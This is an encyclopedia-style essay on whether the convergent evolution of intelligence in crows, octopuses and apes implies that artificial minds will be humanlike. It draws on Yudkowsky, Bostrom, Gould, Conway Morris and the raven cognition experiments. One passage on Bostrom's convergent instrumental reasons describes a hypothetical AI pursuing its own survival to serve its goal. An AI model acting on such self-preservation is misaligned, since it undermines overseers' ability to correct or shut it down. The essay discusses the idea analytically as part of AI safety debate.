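# Convergent evolution of intelligence and how humanlike artificial minds are likely to be

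## The claim that possible minds are vastly varied, and the argument from convergence against it

In convergent evolution, separate lineages independently evolve similar traits that their common ancestor lacked. Intelligence seems to have evolved this way. Crows, octopuses and dolphins all solve problems flexibly, and the last ancestor each shares with humans lived long before large brains appeared in any of these lineages. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have cited such animals in a dispute about how humanlike artificial minds are likely to be.

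The dispute matters for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Proponents of a long-standing argument in that field hold that humans occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds. An artificial mind will therefore probably fall outside that part, and anyone who predicts its behaviour by asking what a person would do in its place will make mistakes. Opponents argue that if evolution produced similar minds in animals several times from different starting points, minds may vary less than proponents assume, and engineers may also end up building something familiar.

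### The vastness claim

The concept of a space of minds goes back to Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and computer scientist. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Sloman (1984) urged researchers to give up the idea of "one major boundary" (quoted in Mind Matters' *AI expert*) between things with minds and things without, and to compare many kinds of "behaving systems" instead. According to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and to ask how different virtual machines (roughly, software designs considered apart from the hardware) might explain those abilities. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, explains that the space includes the animals of this planet, extraterrestrials, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that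 anyone might build.

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used this picture as a warning. His essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on the website Read the Sequences, describes a map of mind design space, the set of all possible minds, with similar designs close together. All humans fit into one dot. Around it lies an ellipse of transhuman minds, which might be much smarter than people but would still be people in some sense, then a wider region of posthuman minds, and finally the sphere of minds in general. Yudkowsky suggested that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a human differs from a petunia. In another version of the map, which Yampolskiy quotes, the human circle sits inside a second tiny circle that holds all biological life. Crows and octopuses are inside that second circle, so the map already allows for a likeness between them and humans.

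Yudkowsky supported the claim that possible minds are vastly varied by counting the minds that a trillion bits (about 125 gigabytes) can specify. Since each bit can be 0 or 1, there are two to the trillionth power combinations, a number roughly 300 billion digits long. The claim "every mind does X" has that many chances to be false, because a single exception refutes it, and the claim "at least one mind does X" has as many chances to be true. Many of the combinations presumably specify no mind at all, but dividing the total by a billion billion would not affect the argument.

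Yudkowsky told readers to "resist the temptation to generalize over all of mind design space", whether by claiming that all minds do something or that none do. This is a narrower conclusion than "AI will be alien". He still thought people could make predictions about a mind if they started from its particular makeup and worked out what that makeup causes. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* gives a later version of the count, with a billion yes-or-no design choices, and states explicitly that one may still reason about what most minds would be like. It adds the hopeful corollary for designers that if most minds have some property people dislike, there may be an unusual design without it.

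The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, described human minds as a "small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of possible minds. He gives the example of the political thinker Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different only because people judge the difference by comparison with other humans. An observer who saw their brains side by side might be unable to tell whose was whose, and the brains would look even more alike under a microscope.

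Bostrom was more concerned with what minds want than with their physical structure, and he made a concession that matters for the argument from animals. An intelligent alien, he wrote, would be a product of evolution, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury, predators or its offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also resent free-riders, as people do. An AI need not care about any of this, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach. A reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, less carefully groups "a random alien or AI" together, as if neither could be expected to share emotions that arose from human ancestral conditions. Bostrom's version is better because it already includes the idea that similar histories produce similar minds. The disagreement is then about which histories count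 as similar.

### Why the size of the space does not settle the matter

Which of the possible mind designs people will actually meet depends on the process that selects them, and the number of possible designs gives no information about that process.

The size of the space of possible minds is also little evidence of its variety. To prove that the space is infinite, Yampolskiy takes a mind with a favourite number N, copies it, changes the copy's favourite number to N+1, and repeats. The proof works, given his rule that one differing fact makes a different mind. But if the first mind is human, the result is infinitely many human minds that differ only in their favourite number. A space can be enormous because it holds many radically different things or many trivial variants, and one has to look at what the bits encode to know which.

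Coin tosses give an exact example of the point about processes. A hundred tosses of a fair coin can produce 2^100 sequences (about 1.27 × 10^30), so nobody will guess the one that comes up. Yet about 96% of those sequences contain between 40 and 60 heads, so a person who bets on that range before the tossing starts will nearly always win. The claim that every sequence has 40 to 60 heads is false, with more than 10^28 counterexamples, but it would still be foolish to bet against that range on a single run.

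We can predict the coarse feature here (how many heads) but not the detail (which tosses came up heads). Even if we knew there would be exactly 50 heads, there would be about 10^29 possible sequences. Minds could be like this. We might be able to safely assume that any capable mind has some form of memory, but have no hope of guessing how that memory works.

A coin that lands heads nine times in ten can produce exactly the same sequences as the fair coin. But it gives more than 80 heads about 99.8% of the time, a range that does not overlap with the fair coin's usual range. So two processes can both be highly predictable and have the same possible outcomes, yet usually produce different ones. Whether AI training resembles evolution in the relevant respects, or differs from it as the weighted coin differs from the fair one, is an empirical question, and counting possible designs cannot answer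 it.

Attempts to map real systems find that they bunch together. In *Cognition spaces* (2026), the complexity scientists Solé, Seoane and colleagues placed animals, robots and software in a space with three axes: computational complexity, the amount of interaction between agents, and agency, which they define as a system's capacity to keep itself in existence through its own activity. Animals spread widely along the agency axis. Artificial systems cluster at high computation and low agency. Their agency is low because people set their objectives and can copy, pause or restart them without loss. Large regions are empty, which Solé and colleagues attribute to accidents of evolutionary history, physical constraints and the limits of what engineers can currently build. A gap left by accident could be filled as soon as somebody tries, whereas one that physics enforces will stay empty. The map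 is conceptual and has no measured coordinates, so it can suggest that AI systems and animals sit apart but doesn't measure the distance between them.

### Four words from evolutionary biology

Animals can resemble each other for several reasons, and only some of them bear on the dispute.

- **Convergence**, in the sense given at the start, is the independent origin of a similar trait. Birds and bats both have wings, and their last common ancestor had none.
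- **Homology** is similarity that comes from a common ancestor. The arm bones inside those same wings are homologous, since birds and bats both inherited them from an early four-limbed animal. Homology is no evidence of convergence.
- **Parallel evolution** lies between the two: a similar trait arises independently, but out of the same inherited genes or cells. Sticklebacks, small fish that moved from the sea into many separate lakes, have repeatedly lost their pelvic spines through changes to one and the same gene.
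- **Contingency** is the dependence of an outcome on earlier events or features that could have been otherwise. In the eyes of vertebrates the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole, which creates a blind spot. Octopus eyes have the fibres behind and no blind spot. Nothing about seeing requires the vertebrate arrangement.

The bird and bat example shows that one organ can be convergent under one description (a wing) and homologous under another (a forelimb). Similarly, crows, octopuses and humans all think with neurons, which their common ancestor probably had already, so any similarity that results simply from having neurons is partly inherited. There is a long-running dispute over how much of evolution's outcome is contingent, most famously between the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Simon Conway Morris.

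### The argument from convergence

With these terms the argument can be put in four steps.

1. Intelligence arose independently several times on Earth.
2. The resulting minds are alike.
3. So the processes that make minds reach only a small part of mind design space.
4. AI training also makes minds, so it may reach the same part.

Mark Daley, a computer scientist and Western University's Chief AI Officer (Western University, *Mark Daley*), makes a bold version of the argument in *The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis*, a short essay on the newsletter Noetic Engines. The essay is undated but discusses ChatGPT, so he wrote it after that system's release in November 2022. Daley observes that primates, birds and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) evolved brains with different architectures, yet all solve complex problems, use tools and communicate. He writes that a primate like himself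 can often understand and even predict the behaviour of a crow or an octopus. He argues that natural selection would be unlikely to keep arriving at similar places if the space of possible intelligences had many dimensions and a complicated shape. He therefore proposes that any system with enough computing power will inevitably develop the features people associate with intelligence, whatever its origin or material. He calls this only the roughest sketch of an idea.

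Daley's argument is weak because it assumes that similar minds would be unlikely to evolve three times in a huge space of possible minds. That would be true if evolution searched the space at random, but natural selection can push different lineages towards similar solutions when the animals face similar problems, however large the space is. Similarly, 100 flips of a fair coin usually give about 50 heads, even though there are about 10^30 possible sequences. The likeness of crows and octopuses to primates is therefore evidence that something narrows the outcomes, but we can't tell from it whether the space itself is narrow or the animals' circumstances were alike. Daley's inference from likeness to a small space makes the same mistake as the inference from a vast space to alien minds, because both ignore the process that determines which minds arise.

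The evidence that intelligent animals have similar minds may also be biased, because people decide which animals count as intelligent and tend to notice abilities they recognise from themselves. They might overlook an animal with a powerful but unfamiliar kind of mind.

The last step, from animals to AI, has a difficulty that Daley admits in a parenthesis. He takes ChatGPT's seeming so unexotic as a further sign of convergence, but its developers trained it on text that humans wrote and then on human reactions to its answers. Its likeness to people may be inheritance from human data, meaning likeness that a system acquires by learning from human text, images or judgements rather than reaching it independently. In evolutionary terms, this is closer to homology than to convergence, so it cannot count as another independent case. It can still make AI systems humanlike. People who only want to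 know what AI will be like may not care how the likeness arose, unless the two routes produce likeness that differs in kind or durability.

The best-known objection to the last step is that animals became alike because they faced the same selection pressures, such as the need to find food, escape predators and deal with rivals, and that AI systems do not face these pressures. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has drawn this contrast in detail. A selection pressure is a feature of the environment that makes some variants leave more descendants than others. Its counterpart in AI, training pressure, is whatever determines which behaviours grow stronger or survive: prediction errors, rewards, and the choices that developers and users make between models.

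### Which traits are supposed to converge

"Humanlike" can refer to at least three things, and much of the dispute comes from confusing them. A capacity is what a mind can do, such as plan ahead or use a tool. Organisation is how the mind works inside, including its representations, which are patterns of activity in a brain or network that stand for something and are used in further processing. A motive is what the mind pursues. Daley and Bostrom could both be right, because Daley's animal evidence is nearly all about capacities, while Bostrom's warning is about motives.

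Kevin Kelly, a writer at the technology magazine *Wired*, takes a middle position. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, Kelly (2015) expects some traits of human thinking to be as common among minds as bilateral symmetry and tubular guts are among animals, while many other possible minds have traits far outside anything that evolved. The comparison gives convergence only limited support, because most animals with bilateral symmetry inherited it from one ancestor. Kelly's (2017) comparison with flight is better. People took the idea of flight from birds, but they built a propeller on a wide fixed wing, a kind of flying unknown in biology. Aeroplanes and birds share a capacity but differ in organisation, and aeroplanes have no motives.

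Kelly also claims that very humanlike thought requires very humanlike wet tissue. He argues that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other only if it has unlimited time and memory, which no real machine has. That is correct, but it shows only that some ways of thinking might be slow or need a lot of memory on silicon. He does not estimate how slow they would be or whether these demands would matter. More recently, in *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (The Technium, 2025), he suggests that intelligence is a compound of many elements, such as long-term memory and spatial awareness, which engineers will combine in different strengths into thousands of types of mind. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, in combinations that do not follow the familiar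 pattern. On these views, an AI could match animals in some capacities and still be a very odd mind overall.

The strongest support for the claim that possible minds vary vastly in their motives is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom says in a note that it does not make an arbitrary goal easy to install in practice. He lists three grounds for predicting what an AI will want: the competence of its designers, inheritance from a human template (he was thinking of a digital copy of a brain), and "convergent instrumental reasons", which are reasons to pursue something because it helps with almost any goal. Staying in existence is the standard example, since an agent that survives can do more to achieve its goals.

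This last reason produces a convergence that does not depend on shared ancestry or shared environments, but the convergence is limited. Many animals behave as if survival mattered for its own sake, whereas Bostrom's sand-counter would protect itself only while that helped it count more sand.

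## What repeated evolution can and cannot prove

The argument from convergence depends on how repeatable evolution is. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould asked readers to imagine "replaying life's tape" by returning to an early point in the history of life, erasing everything that came afterwards, and letting evolution run again. He expected the replay to look nothing like the original. His evidence came from the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of animals from more than 500 million years ago, many with body plans that no living animal has. Gould saw no sign that the survivors were better designed than the rest, so he compared mass extinctions to lotteries, as Orgogozo (2015) explains in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*. One survivor was *Pikaia*, a small swimming animal that Gould took for an ancestor of the vertebrates, and if it had died out, there might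 have been no crows, dolphins or people.

Simon Conway Morris studied the same fossils and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected many examples of convergence and argued that once complex life existed, something like human intelligence was nearly inevitable. He also thought that life itself might hardly ever begin, hence the book's subtitle, "Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe".

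Gould and Conway Morris were partly answering different questions, because the result of a replay depends on where the tape restarts and what has changed. In *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, Wong quotes passages in which Gould restarts from identical conditions and others in which he alters a small early event. Wong proposes treating contingency as a probability, the chance that an outcome evolves within a stated range of scenarios. Intelligence could then be almost certain to evolve from animals that already have simple nervous systems, yet extremely unlikely on a planet where life has not started. Calling intelligence "inevitable" or "a fluke" therefore means little unless the range of scenarios is specified.

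Biologists can replay evolution on a small scale in the laboratory, and in two such experiments, as with the coin tosses, only the broad outcome was predictable. Orgogozo describes one in which researchers grew 115 separate populations of a single strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, adapted to 37°C, at 42.2°C for 2,000 generations. Every population adapted. The researchers sequenced one clone from each and found more than 1,000 mutations, most of which seemed to affect one of two molecular pathways. In the other experiment, eight yeast populations adapted to a shortage of sulphate, and 15 of the 16 sequenced clones had extra copies of the same sulphate transporter gene.

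These results support Conway Morris's view for simple traits over short periods. They are weaker evidence about brains, which took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Orgogozo warns that populations that reliably reach the nearest good solution in the short run may not reach the best one in the long run.

Not every long-run convergence counts against Gould, whose wider target was the idea that natural selection alone can explain the large-scale history of life. McConwell and Currie argue in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency* that what a convergence implies for his view depends on the process that caused it. It undermines his view if selection pushed two lineages to the same solution from very different starting points, but supports it if both lineages inherited a way of developing that left them few options, because history then explains much of the convergence.

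### From bodies to minds

Gould was mostly writing about animal body plans, which he regarded as a small sample of the many that would have worked equally well. Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton make this point in *Convergent minds*, their introduction to a 2017 issue of the journal *Interface Focus* about minds. They interpret his thesis as a claim about how stable evolutionary outcomes are across possible histories, given accidents such as the survival of *Pikaia* or the meteor that ended the dinosaurs.

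Mental capacities could be more likely than bodies to evolve again. If *Pikaia* had died out, no animal would have had a vertebrate brain, but some other animal might have evolved planning or tool use with a different kind of brain. Octopuses solve problems flexibly without a vertebrate body, and their lineage split from the human lineage before *Pikaia* lived. So Gould could be right about bodies even if capacities converge strongly. His view is harder to reconcile with strong convergence in organisation, because a brain is part of the body and its layout depends on the same kind of accident.

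McShea (2017), in *Logic, passion and the problem of convergence*, treats the convergence of reasoning and the convergence of motives as separate questions. He revives the philosopher David Hume's view that reason can work out how to get something but cannot move anyone to act without a want that comes from elsewhere. He thinks logic, calculation and problem-solving are likely to converge in thinking species, given certain assumptions, even in other ecologies or on other worlds. He thinks wants, preferences, cares and emotions are much less likely to converge.

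This is plausible because the rules of logic are the same in every environment, while which desires benefit an animal depends on how it lives. But McShea's argument is philosophical, and observations of what intelligent animals care about could weaken it.

### When convergence is evidence of constraint

*Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* describes how the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro used convergence to argue that there are few ways to build a mind. He reasoned that if almost any mechanism could produce a given mental state, distantly related animals should rarely evolve similar structures for it. They often do, for example in their eyes and in the way their brains divide into specialised parts, so he concluded that something limits the options.

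The cause of repeated evolution matters when drawing conclusions about AI. George McGhee's *Convergent Evolution* attributes much of it to ecology. *On the Limits of Diversity*, Klimentidis's (2012) review of the book, summarises its view as being that the planet has a finite number of niches and that many organisms exploit each one. A limit on the number of niches on Earth might not apply to an AI, but a limit on workable mechanisms might.

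Researchers need to know that a limit exists before asking which one is at work. Repeated evolution is good evidence of a limit only if the lineages acquired the trait independently, the count includes lineages that did not acquire it, and researchers did not choose the lineages because they had it.

**Independence.** Cartmill (2017), in *Convergent?*, argues that identifying a convergence requires knowing how widespread the trait is and whether the ancestor had it. Suppose species A and B are close relatives, C and D are close relatives, and only A and C can plan ahead. A and C may each have evolved planning, or the common ancestor of all four could plan and B and D each lost the ability. Both histories involve two changes, so a researcher has to look at more distant relatives to choose between them. Cartmill warns that some animals that appear to have kept a simple ancestral mind may have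 lost capacities independently.

Nobody thinks that the last common ancestor of octopuses and crows, a tiny worm, could plan, so it is unlikely that both inherited this ability while other lineages lost it. But they may have inherited simpler traits that helped intelligence evolve in both. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives eyes as an example. The eyes of humans, octopuses and fruit flies differ greatly in anatomy, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the animals' common ancestor already had. Something equally inconspicuous in that ancestor might have made large brains possible in several of its descendants.

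The problem gets worse the more closely related the species are. According to *A cerebellar substrate for cognition evolved multiple times independently in mammals*, the outer parts of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, expanded to similar levels in distantly related mammals. These expansions happened separately, but each began with a cerebellum, so repeated increases in the complexity of mammal behaviour may come partly from selection on the same inherited structure. The clever brains of birds and mammals may also have evolved from shared neural building blocks.

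Lineages can also influence each other's evolution. Birds and mammals have lived alongside each other for most of their history, and a clever predator or competitor makes life more demanding for the animals around it. If mammals became clever partly because birds did, or the reverse, they are not two independent trials. It is hard to say how large this effect is. Mammals also competed with many animals that never became clever, and much of the competition that rewards intelligence probably takes place within a species or between close relatives. Octopuses are more clearly independent because they evolved in the sea, though marine mammals live there too.

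Orgogozo complains that biologists tend to cherry-pick examples of convergence and then look for a shared environmental cause. For example, camouflage seems to fully explain why animals in snowy places are white only if one ignores the snow flea, which is dark and lives on the surface of the snow. Lists of the genes behind repeated changes have the same fault, because they leave out cases where researchers tested a likely gene and found that it wasn't involved.

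The sticklebacks are a better model because the evidence gives a rate, not just a count of repeated cases. Researchers surveyed 13 populations with reduced pelvic spines and found deletions in the same stretch of DNA, which controls one gene, in nine of them. The other four had reduced spines without such a deletion.

A comparable figure for intelligence gives much weaker support to convergence. *A multi trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* reports complex brains and cognition in only three of about 34 phyla (major divisions) of bilaterians, the animals with bilateral symmetry. The three phyla contain vertebrates, octopuses and insects.

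**Choice of cases.** Essays about convergent minds discuss crows, octopuses and dolphins because these animals are clever. Animals chosen for that reason are useful for studying how intelligence works, but they are poor evidence of how often it evolves. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, trace the bias towards familiar abilities to researchers taking the traits they look for from human psychology.

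Even the number of convergences depends on how "mind" or "cognition" is defined. Cartmill reserves "mind" for animals with mental events and consciousness, which he thinks are probably limited to vertebrates, and this would exclude the octopus. Keijzer (2017), in *Evolutionary convergence and biologically embodied cognition*, wants a concept of cognition that covers a broad range of living things, which would include many more lineages. Anyone who chooses the definition after seeing the animals can therefore raise or lower the number of convergences.

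### An illustration with numbers

The following figures, all invented except the count of phyla, illustrate the effect of these conditions. Suppose a lineage has a 0.5 chance of evolving some trait under "constraint" and a 0.05 chance under "vastness". The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under constraint divided by its probability under vastness.

| Evidence | Probability under constraint | Probability under vastness | Ratio, constraint to vastness |
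|---|---|---|---|
| Three of four independent lineages have the trait | 0.25 | 0.000475 | about 526 to 1 |
| Two of three independent lineages have it | 0.375 | 0.007125 | about 53 to 1 |
| One lineage, picked without regard to the trait, has it | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 to 1 |
| Every lineage has it, because someone chose them for having it | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Three of 34 independent lineages have it | 0.00000035 | 0.153 | about 1 to 440,000 |

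In the top row, any one of the four lineages could be the one that lacks the trait, so the probability is 4 × 0.5³ × 0.5 = 0.25 under constraint and 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 = 0.000475 under vastness. If two of the three successes share a cause, as birds and mammals might, it is safer to count them as one. This leaves two successes in three lineages and cuts the ratio to about a tenth of its original value. If lineages are chosen because they have the trait, they provide no evidence, however many there are, since they would have it under either hypothesis.

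The bottom row is weaker evidence for vastness than it seems. Many phyla consist of small worms or of animals that stay fixed in one place, and a large brain might be of little use to them. If constraint means only that active, long-lived animals tend to become clever, those phyla do not belong in the count. Counting phyla also treats crows, dolphins and humans as a single success. The same history of life can support either side depending on which lineages are included, and there is no agreed list.

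An estimate also depends on the prior odds, not only on the likelihood ratio. Someone who initially thought vastness was 100 times more likely than constraint would, after seeing evidence that favored constraint by 526 to 1, think constraint was about five times more likely than vastness.

These ratios compare two hypotheses about animal lineages on Earth. They don't measure the chance that AI training will produce the trait. A person who starts with even odds and sees the evidence in the top row should become 99.8% confident in constraint. If the constraint comes from the problem itself, because any system that solves it needs the trait, they might expect an AI to acquire the trait more than half the time. If the constraint comes from the need to find food and avoid predators, the chance for an AI might be 1%, and their overall estimate for AI would be close to 1%. Evidence from more animals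 would make them more confident in the constraint without changing that estimate. In Wong's terms, AI training lies outside the range of scenarios to which the probability applies.

### Why humans always find intelligence in their own past

The human lineage is not a case we chose at random. Shulman and Bostrom make this point against philosophers and engineers who reason that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. They compare a scenario in which most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with one in which only one such planet in 10^1000 does. In both scenarios, every civilisation that looks into its origins will find that evolution produced its ancestors, so we cannot tell from our own evolution which scenario is real. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories contain anyone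 to observe them.

Whether our own evolution is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some class, such as evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that class will find that intelligence evolved in its past, so this finding is not evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes the scenario in which intelligence evolves easily 10^1000 times more likely than before, which outweighs any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to settling an empirical question on nearly a priori grounds, and they examine what the biology implies without the Self-Indication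 Assumption.

Convergent evolution is evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because humans could have found themselves on a planet where crows and octopuses stayed unintelligent, though not on one where human ancestors did. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation. Suppose it evolves on either 1% or 100% of the planets that have observers like us. Finding it on Earth favours the higher figure by 100 to 1, because we would have been here to look in either case. The intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants similarly makes it less likely that getting from the first simple nervous systems to fairly complex brains required an extremely improbable step.

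Repeated evolution only partly escapes the bias, because all descendants of the common ancestor share any luck it had, along with any luck in the planet's geology or its place in the Solar System. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three explanations that fit the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. The last stretch, from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to that of a human, may be very hard. Or the common ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, and observers appear only where that happened. The fact that no other species has reached the human level may not favour the second explanation, because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, the first species to get there may take over the niche and prevent others from following, as humans have done by driving other species to extinction.

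Shulman and Bostrom asked how hard human-level AI would be to build, and their evidence bears much less on how humanlike it would be. They caution that a clever animal may have a cognitive architecture unlike that of human ancestors in ways nobody has observed. Chess programs, for comparison, beat people by methods that do not carry over to other tasks. This somewhat weakens the animal evidence about how hard AI is to build, since an octopus's methods might not scale up to human level. It is a more serious problem for judging whether minds are alike, because two animals might pass the same test even if their minds work very differently.

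### The hard-steps debate

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter made a related argument from the timing of human evolution. Intelligence took about four billion years to appear on Earth, a large part of the period in which the planet can support life. Carter saw no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, we would probably have appeared much earlier. He inferred that it is probably much longer, and that intelligence evolved unusually quickly on Earth by luck.

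In the model that grew out of this argument, evolution has to pass several "hard steps" in order. A step is hard if its expected waiting time is longer than the whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Most attempts fail, but in a rare success the three hardest locks might take 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, even though their averages differ by up to a factor of 100. Anyone who hears only about successes can't tell from the times how hard the hard locks were.

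The timing of human evolution still gives some evidence of how many hard steps there were. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ, so among planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, a fraction (*t*/*T*)ⁿ will have succeeded by time *t*. Humans appeared with about a fifth of Earth's habitable period left. By this stage, about 80% of successful planets would have finished if there were one hard step, about 21% if there were seven (Hanson's result), and only about 1% if there were 20. A large number of hard steps is therefore unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one can plausibly have occurred in the six million years since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, because hard steps tend to spread out over the whole period in successful histories.

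In 2025 Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright challenged the model in *Science Advances*, proposing that there may have been no hard steps at all. They suggested that humans appeared late because Earth's surface was unsuitable for them, and for some of the necessary earlier stages, until conditions such as oxygen levels changed. Each stage then evolved fairly soon after conditions allowed it. They also argued that an innovation that seems to have evolved only once need not have been improbable. The first lineage to achieve it may have shut out later ones, or others may have achieved it and died out without leaving a trace.

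A defender of hard steps can accept much of this. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered such waits, using the build-up of oxygen as their example, and found that they lower the maximum number of hard steps because they leave less time for improbable events. That limit still allows for a few hard steps, or none. Geological evidence could help to distinguish the two accounts. If Mills and colleagues are right, the major innovations should follow soon after the environmental changes that permitted them, whereas a hard step could come at any time after it became possible.

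If Mills and colleagues are right, intelligent life may be common in the universe. That would agree with Conway Morris on one point but contradict his idea that the universe is lonely. We still wouldn't know whether the inhabitants of other planets think or want as humans do, because both models treat the arrival of intelligent observers as a single event and address only its likelihood and timing.

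## Experiments with crows and ravens

Corvids, the family of crows, ravens, jays and magpies, are the best-known case of intelligence evolving outside the mammals. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argued in *The Mentality of Crows* (*Science*, 2004) that corvids and apes had separately evolved the same four mental tools: causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and prospection, which means thinking about future events. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived roughly 300 million years ago and very probably had none of them. Miller, Claisse and colleagues still cite this argument in *Development of cognition in corvids* (2026) as a reason to compare corvids with primates.

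Seed, Emery and Clayton (*Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*, 2009) compared the convergent evolution of intelligence in corvids and apes to that of wings in birds, bats and pterosaurs (extinct flying reptiles). A bird's wing extends the whole limb, a pterosaur's hung from one long finger, and a bat's stretches across four. Intelligent minds could likewise share an ability but be organised differently. Seed and colleagues therefore wanted to test the convergence hypothesis further by examining whether similar conditions drove the evolution of intelligence in both groups and whether similar mental processes produce their similar behaviour.

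Corvids and apes may have evolved intelligence under similar conditions. An animal that has to learn about the world starts breeding later than one that acts on instinct. Seed and colleagues argued that intelligence makes up for this delay only where the environment is complex and unpredictable. Ancestral apes depended on ripe fruit in forests that an unstable climate kept changing. Corvids do not rely on ripe fruit, but many species hide food and have to find it later. Scrub-jays remember what they hid and when, so they can collect perishable food before it spoils. Rooks eat more than 170 kinds of plants and animals and get over half their food by digging. Many of the leading explanations of ape intelligence could therefore apply to corvids too, but as of 2009 researchers had not fully confirmed or refuted any of them.

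### Ravens and apes on the same tests

Most experiments test one ability in one species, so it is hard to compare corvids with apes overall. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted a set of tests that other researchers had designed for chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. In the original study, the children and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical problems, but the children did better than both kinds of ape on social ones.

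Pika and colleagues raised eight ravens by hand and tested them on nine physical and six social tasks at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age. One bird stopped taking part during the second round. In a spatial task, the experimenter put food under one of three cups and then swapped the cups, so a guess would be right a third of the time. In a causal task with two cups, the experimenter shook the empty one, which made no sound, and lifted the other without shaking it. A raven that understood that food rattles should have chosen the second cup. In a social task, a person tried and failed to open the cup with the food in it, and the raven had to work out from this which cup to choose.

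The ravens did best at comparing quantities and worst on the spatial tasks, and their scores did not change detectably with age. The table compares them with the apes from the original study. Each figure is an ape's odds of choosing correctly divided by a raven's, so 1 would mean equal performance. The figures are calculated from the coefficients of Pika and colleagues' statistical model.

| Kind of task | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
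|---|---|---|
| Space | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Communication | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Causality | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Quantity | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Reading intentions | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The apes were ahead on every kind of task, but only the spatial gap is large. With eight ravens, the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance, though they could also be real, since a study this small would often miss a modest difference. Pika and colleagues tested whether the gap varied with the kind of task and got a p-value of 0.059, which they call significant although it is slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. They found no significant difference between the species on three further tasks for which they could not calculate a chance level, such as following a person's gaze. The word "parallel" in their title is a fair description of most of the scores but overstates the similarity on spatial tasks.

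The poor spatial scores are surprising in birds that fly acrobatically and remember where they hid food. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a rival for the food. Such rivalry would probably have lowered their scores on the other food tasks as well, so it doesn't explain why the spatial scores in particular were low.

Results from other species suggest that the tests are not a good measure of general intelligence. Long-tailed macaques and olive baboons performed about as well as the apes. Four species of parrot scored at chance on every scale, even though parrots perform impressively in other experiments. This may be because the ravens' testers had raised them, while the parrots' testers had not. Pika and colleagues also concede that the skills tested may not differ much between species. Since monkeys do about as well as apes on these tests, the ravens'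 results can show that ravens share some of apes' abilities, but not that they reach the limits of what apes can do.

### Planning, or choosing what has paid before

In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens could plan for events unrelated to hiding food. They taught five ravens to open a puzzle box with a tool and to trade a token with a person for a reward. Later, with the box out of sight, they offered the birds the tool among several useless objects. The ravens usually took the tool and used it when the box came back, which in one version of the experiment was 17 hours later. They also tended to pass up a small piece of food to get the tool.

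Psychologists call this design the spoon test, in which the subject has to pick up a tool now for a later problem. Its weakness is that the right tool is often the only object offered that has ever led to food, so an animal might take it because it has become attractive, without thinking about the future.

The ethologist Johan Lind tested this explanation with a computer simulation in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018). Associative learning is learning that one thing leads to another. In Lind's model, an object that regularly comes before food acquires a value of its own. A simplified version of the rule is

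*new value = old value + a × (reward − old value)*

where *a* is the speed of learning. Suppose the food in the box is worth 10, *a* is 0.1 and the tool starts with a value of 0. After ten successful uses, the tool is worth about 6.5. The learner will then choose it over useless objects worth 0, and also over a morsel of food worth 2. These numbers are invented, but they show how something that looks like planning and self-control can come from past rewards alone.

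Lind's simulated learner reproduced the main patterns in the raven experiment and in a 2006 experiment in which apes saved tools for later use. The ravens and apes could therefore have made their choices without imagining the future, though this doesn't prove that they learn the way the simulation does. Lind added that people tend to underestimate associative learning in animals, although AI systems using related methods had already beaten humans at chess.

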